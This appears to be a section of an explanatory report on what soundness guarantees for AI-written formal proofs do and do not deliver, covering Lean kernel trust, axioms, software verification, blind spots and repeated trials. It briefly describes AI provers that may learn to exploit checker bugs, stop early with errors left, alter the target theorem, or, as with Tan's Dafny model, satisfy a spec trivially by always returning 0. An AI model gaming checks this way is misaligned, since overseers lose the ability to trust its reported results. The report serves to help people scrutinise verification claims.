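Zhang and colleagues distinguish *target fidelity*, which means that all the parts refer to the same mathematical claim, from *verifier adequacy*, which means that the program enforces the real conditions and not just the format. Running the correct example tests only part of verifier adequacy, because it exposes a program that rejects that right answer but not one that accepts wrong answers. In the tiling problem, a program that lacks a test for overlaps would still accept the correct example. The audit and the final inspection have to catch such an omission, and both depend on judgment. Adding deliberately wrong examples, such as an arrangement with one overlap, would test soundness more directly.

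### Trusting the checker and its axioms

Lean's kernel is small, so relatively little code has to be right. But Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug and could have more. A rare bug matters more when an AI system writes the proofs, because a system rewarded for accepted proofs may come across the bug and learn to exploit it.

The main protection against a kernel bug is to check the same proof with several programs. Lean can export a proof for other programs to check, as its chief architect, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026). Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The programmers could still misunderstand the rules in the same way, but that is a much smaller risk than a bug in one program.

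For the largest proofs, people have little to rely on besides the checker. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written as about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any human could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

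A correct kernel can also accept a proof that assumes too much, because a Lean file can declare its own axioms. If a file declares an unproved conjecture as an axiom and derives a theorem from it, Lean accepts the derivation, even though it shows only that the theorem holds if the conjecture does. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, teaches students to find such conditional results with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

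### Proofs about software

In software verification, the formal statement describes how a program should behave, and the assumptions include a model of the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent example, a project with the company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. It turned the tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, which the proof assistant Rocq checked.

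The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls the library. They guarantee that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes. The programs also have to be single-threaded and run in a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

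Within those limits, the guarantee is far stronger than testing because it covers every input, which no set of tests could do. The work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that took about 64 megabytes of data to trigger. That is close to the size limit, and the guarantee would not cover a bug that needed twice as much data. It also would not cover a decoder that displays the wrong picture without crashing.

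Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Anthropic project supports their point. Fuzz tests provided ready-made specifications for "does not crash", but somebody would have to write one for "decodes the image correctly".

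The program that people run may also differ from the one in the proof. Anthropic's FlashProve produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean and wrote a slow Lean verifier that the proof covers. For everyday use, they supply a faster verifier in C++. The two agreed on every test, but this doesn't prove that they always agree. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

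### Running the final check

A system that consults Lean throughout its work can still return a broken proof. In Ax-Prover, a language model called the Prover writes a Lean file piece by piece and checks for errors with a tool after each piece. A separate agent, the Verifier, then compiles the file with the same tool. Breen and colleagues explain that they repeat the check because the Prover may run out of steps and return an incomplete proof, and because it sometimes stops early although errors remain.

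A file that contains `sorry` still compiles with just a warning, so the Verifier accepts a file only if it has no errors and contains neither `sorry` nor the equivalent `admit`. The Verifier is a language model, although ordinary code could apply such a simple rule. The rule doesn't check that the theorem is still the one the user supplied. Because the Prover can edit the file, a careful user would add a comparator to check this.

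The final check of a very large proof needs a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Anthropic's technical report also describes a final pass that rechecked all 29,511 theorems the result depends on.

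Without a formal proof, a mathematical error can go unnoticed until after release. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, including repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

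The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for Lean. About 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single random error would more likely than not have been in one of them. How Lean works is stronger evidence, because a proof whose central argument depends on a wrong sign would not compile. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but told Scientific American that some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

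### Steps that the model never proposes

Soundness says nothing about whether a system will find a proof. A checker can only judge the steps it receives, and some problems need a step that the model never suggests. Sunkaraneni and colleagues separate this problem from bad luck. Let q be the chance that one proposal is good, which varies from case to case. The chance that k proposals include no good one is the average of (1 − q)^k over all cases, and

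average of (1 − q)^k = B + R_k

B is the share of cases where q is exactly 0, called *blind spots*. R_k is the contribution of the other cases, where a good proposal was possible but didn't appear. More proposals shrink R_k towards 0 but leave B unchanged.

Suppose that q, the chance that a proposal succeeds, is 0 in a fifth of cases and 0.3 in the rest. With eight proposals, all fail 24.6 per cent of the time; with 16, all fail 20.3 per cent of the time. No number of proposals can bring the failure rate below 20 per cent.

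The software-repair experiment with GPT-5.4 nano has a similar pattern. Doubling the attempts from eight to 16 produced a correct repair for only one more of the 500 tasks. Of the 118 tasks that the full system failed, 105 had no correct repair among the eight attempts, so with a perfect checker the system could have solved only the other 13.

This plateau doesn't prove that q is 0 for the remaining tasks. A task with a success rate of one in a thousand would also produce no successes in 16 attempts about 98 per cent of the time. But in practice both cases call for much the same remedy, which is to change what the model proposes, through further training or by adding a different model.

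Blind spots matter more in long solutions. With an exact check for progressing-sound steps, a run of up to L steps fails with probability at most L × (B + R_k). If B is 1 per cent at each step and L is 50, up to half of all runs could fail under this bound, even with unlimited proposals.

### Steps that the checker cannot express

A model may also have the right idea but no way to state it. Until someone wrote definitions for the Hodge conjecture in Lean, no Lean proof could contain a step about it. This limit is often temporary because libraries grow, but as they grow, the names of existing theorems can change. Breen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model released in April 2025, relied on a theorem name that Mathlib had marked as outdated the month before. Once a library removes an old name, a step that uses it fails even if the mathematics is right.

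Having to express everything formally can also expose flaws in a proof. In one of Breen and colleagues' case studies, a cryptography researcher used Ax-Prover to formalise a recent result about matrices. The work took two days on a laptop and revealed a subtle gap in the original argument.

### Choosing problems and understanding the answers

Lean accepts a correct proof whether the theorem is trivial or important. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 of OpenAI's number theory manuscripts and considered only seven relevant. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

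A checked proof may also fail to help people understand why a theorem is true. The physicists who approved the Yang–Mills statement said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a stand-in for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

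However, a formal proof contains every detail, so people or other AI systems can extract an explanation from it later. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to produce readable accounts of the argument. Even if a correct proof is opaque, mathematicians at least know they won't waste effort trying to understand a false result.

The quality of the formal code affects how easy it is to judge what a soundness guarantee delivers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experts on Lean and Mathlib, support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics. But they warn that rushing to formalise everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

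### Does a sound checker make unlimited trial safe?

Many of these limits matter less if a system can keep trying. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense when it writes proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The argument is strong, and it depends on the checker being exact. Suppose that every attempt is wrong and that the checker accepts each wrong attempt with a small, independent probability. The table shows the chance that it accepts at least one:

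| Wrong acceptances per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A learned checker with an error rate of 0.1 per cent may be good enough to review one proof, but not to filter a thousand attempts at a false theorem. With a sound checker, more attempts take more computation but never let an invalid proof through. A system can therefore use thousands of unreliable agents to search and still produce a reliable proof.

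But the guarantee in the first row of the table covers only the formal statement. If the statement has an unintended easy proof, a longer search is more likely to find it, as Tan's Dafny model did when it wrote a program that always returned 0. A longer search is also more likely to hit a fault in the checker. The more a developer relies on unlimited attempts, the more carefully people need to examine the statement before the search begins.

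A soundness guarantee covers only wrong acceptances. A million failed searches for a proof don't show that a statement is false, since the search may be missing a proof that exists. To show that the statement is false, the system would have to prove its negation.

### Questions to ask about "verified reasoning"

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people mean many different things when they call something formally verified. These questions help to pin down a particular claim:

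1. **What is the exact formal statement, and who compared it with the claim?** The comparison should involve someone who knows the subject and didn't write the proof. In a discussion of standards for such proofs, a member of the Lean community recommends publishing the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, so that a comparator has a clear target.
2. **How much of the claim does the statement cover?** It may be a corollary, a special case or a guarantee for inputs below a certain size.
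3. **What does the proof assume?** For mathematics, ask for the list of axioms. For software, ask what the model of the computer leaves out.
4. **Did fixed rules or a learned model accept the steps?** A learned model's approval is a prediction, even if exact labels trained it.
5. **Who ran the complete check, and can an outsider repeat it?** A good answer names the version of the checker, the hardware it needs and any independent kernel that agreed.
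6. **Is the checked version the one people will read or run?** A paper or a faster program needs its own evidence that it matches.
7. **How many problems did the system attempt?** Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell from the successes how likely the model is to solve the next problem.
8. **Can anyone explain the argument?** If not, the theorem may still be true, but mathematicians will find it hard to adapt the method to other problems.
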